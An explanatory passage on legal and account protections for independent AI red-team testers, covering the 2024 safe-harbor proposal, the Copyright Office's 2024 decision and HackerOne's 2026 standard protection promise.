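Some of what is known about released models comes from testers the developer never invited, such as the anonymous researcher who tested Grok 4. These testers risk losing their accounts, because developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Testers in the United States also worry about being sued under laws against computer intrusion and bypassing digital locks.

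In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Developers would agree not to sue these testers and not to close their accounts, with an independent body deciding who qualifies for the account protection. Without such promises, the researchers argued, companies can choose their own critics, and cautious testers will avoid the subjects that most need attention. Several hundred researchers signed an open letter in support.

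A developer can object that a criminal who gets caught will claim to be doing research. This concern is fair for requests about weapons, where a single answer can be dangerous whoever asked for it, but much weaker for bias, sycophancy or bad medical advice, which testers can study without obtaining anything dangerous.

The request has had limited success. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the law on digital locks for research into AI models' trustworthiness. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' terms and account closures, which an exemption would not change. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise of protection for good-faith AI research, but each company decides whether to adopt it. Bounty programmes also offer some protection, but only for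 the kinds of testing the company has approved.

Open-weight models are easier to study in this respect. A tester who has downloaded one doesn't need an account, so the developer can't cut off access over an embarrassing finding.
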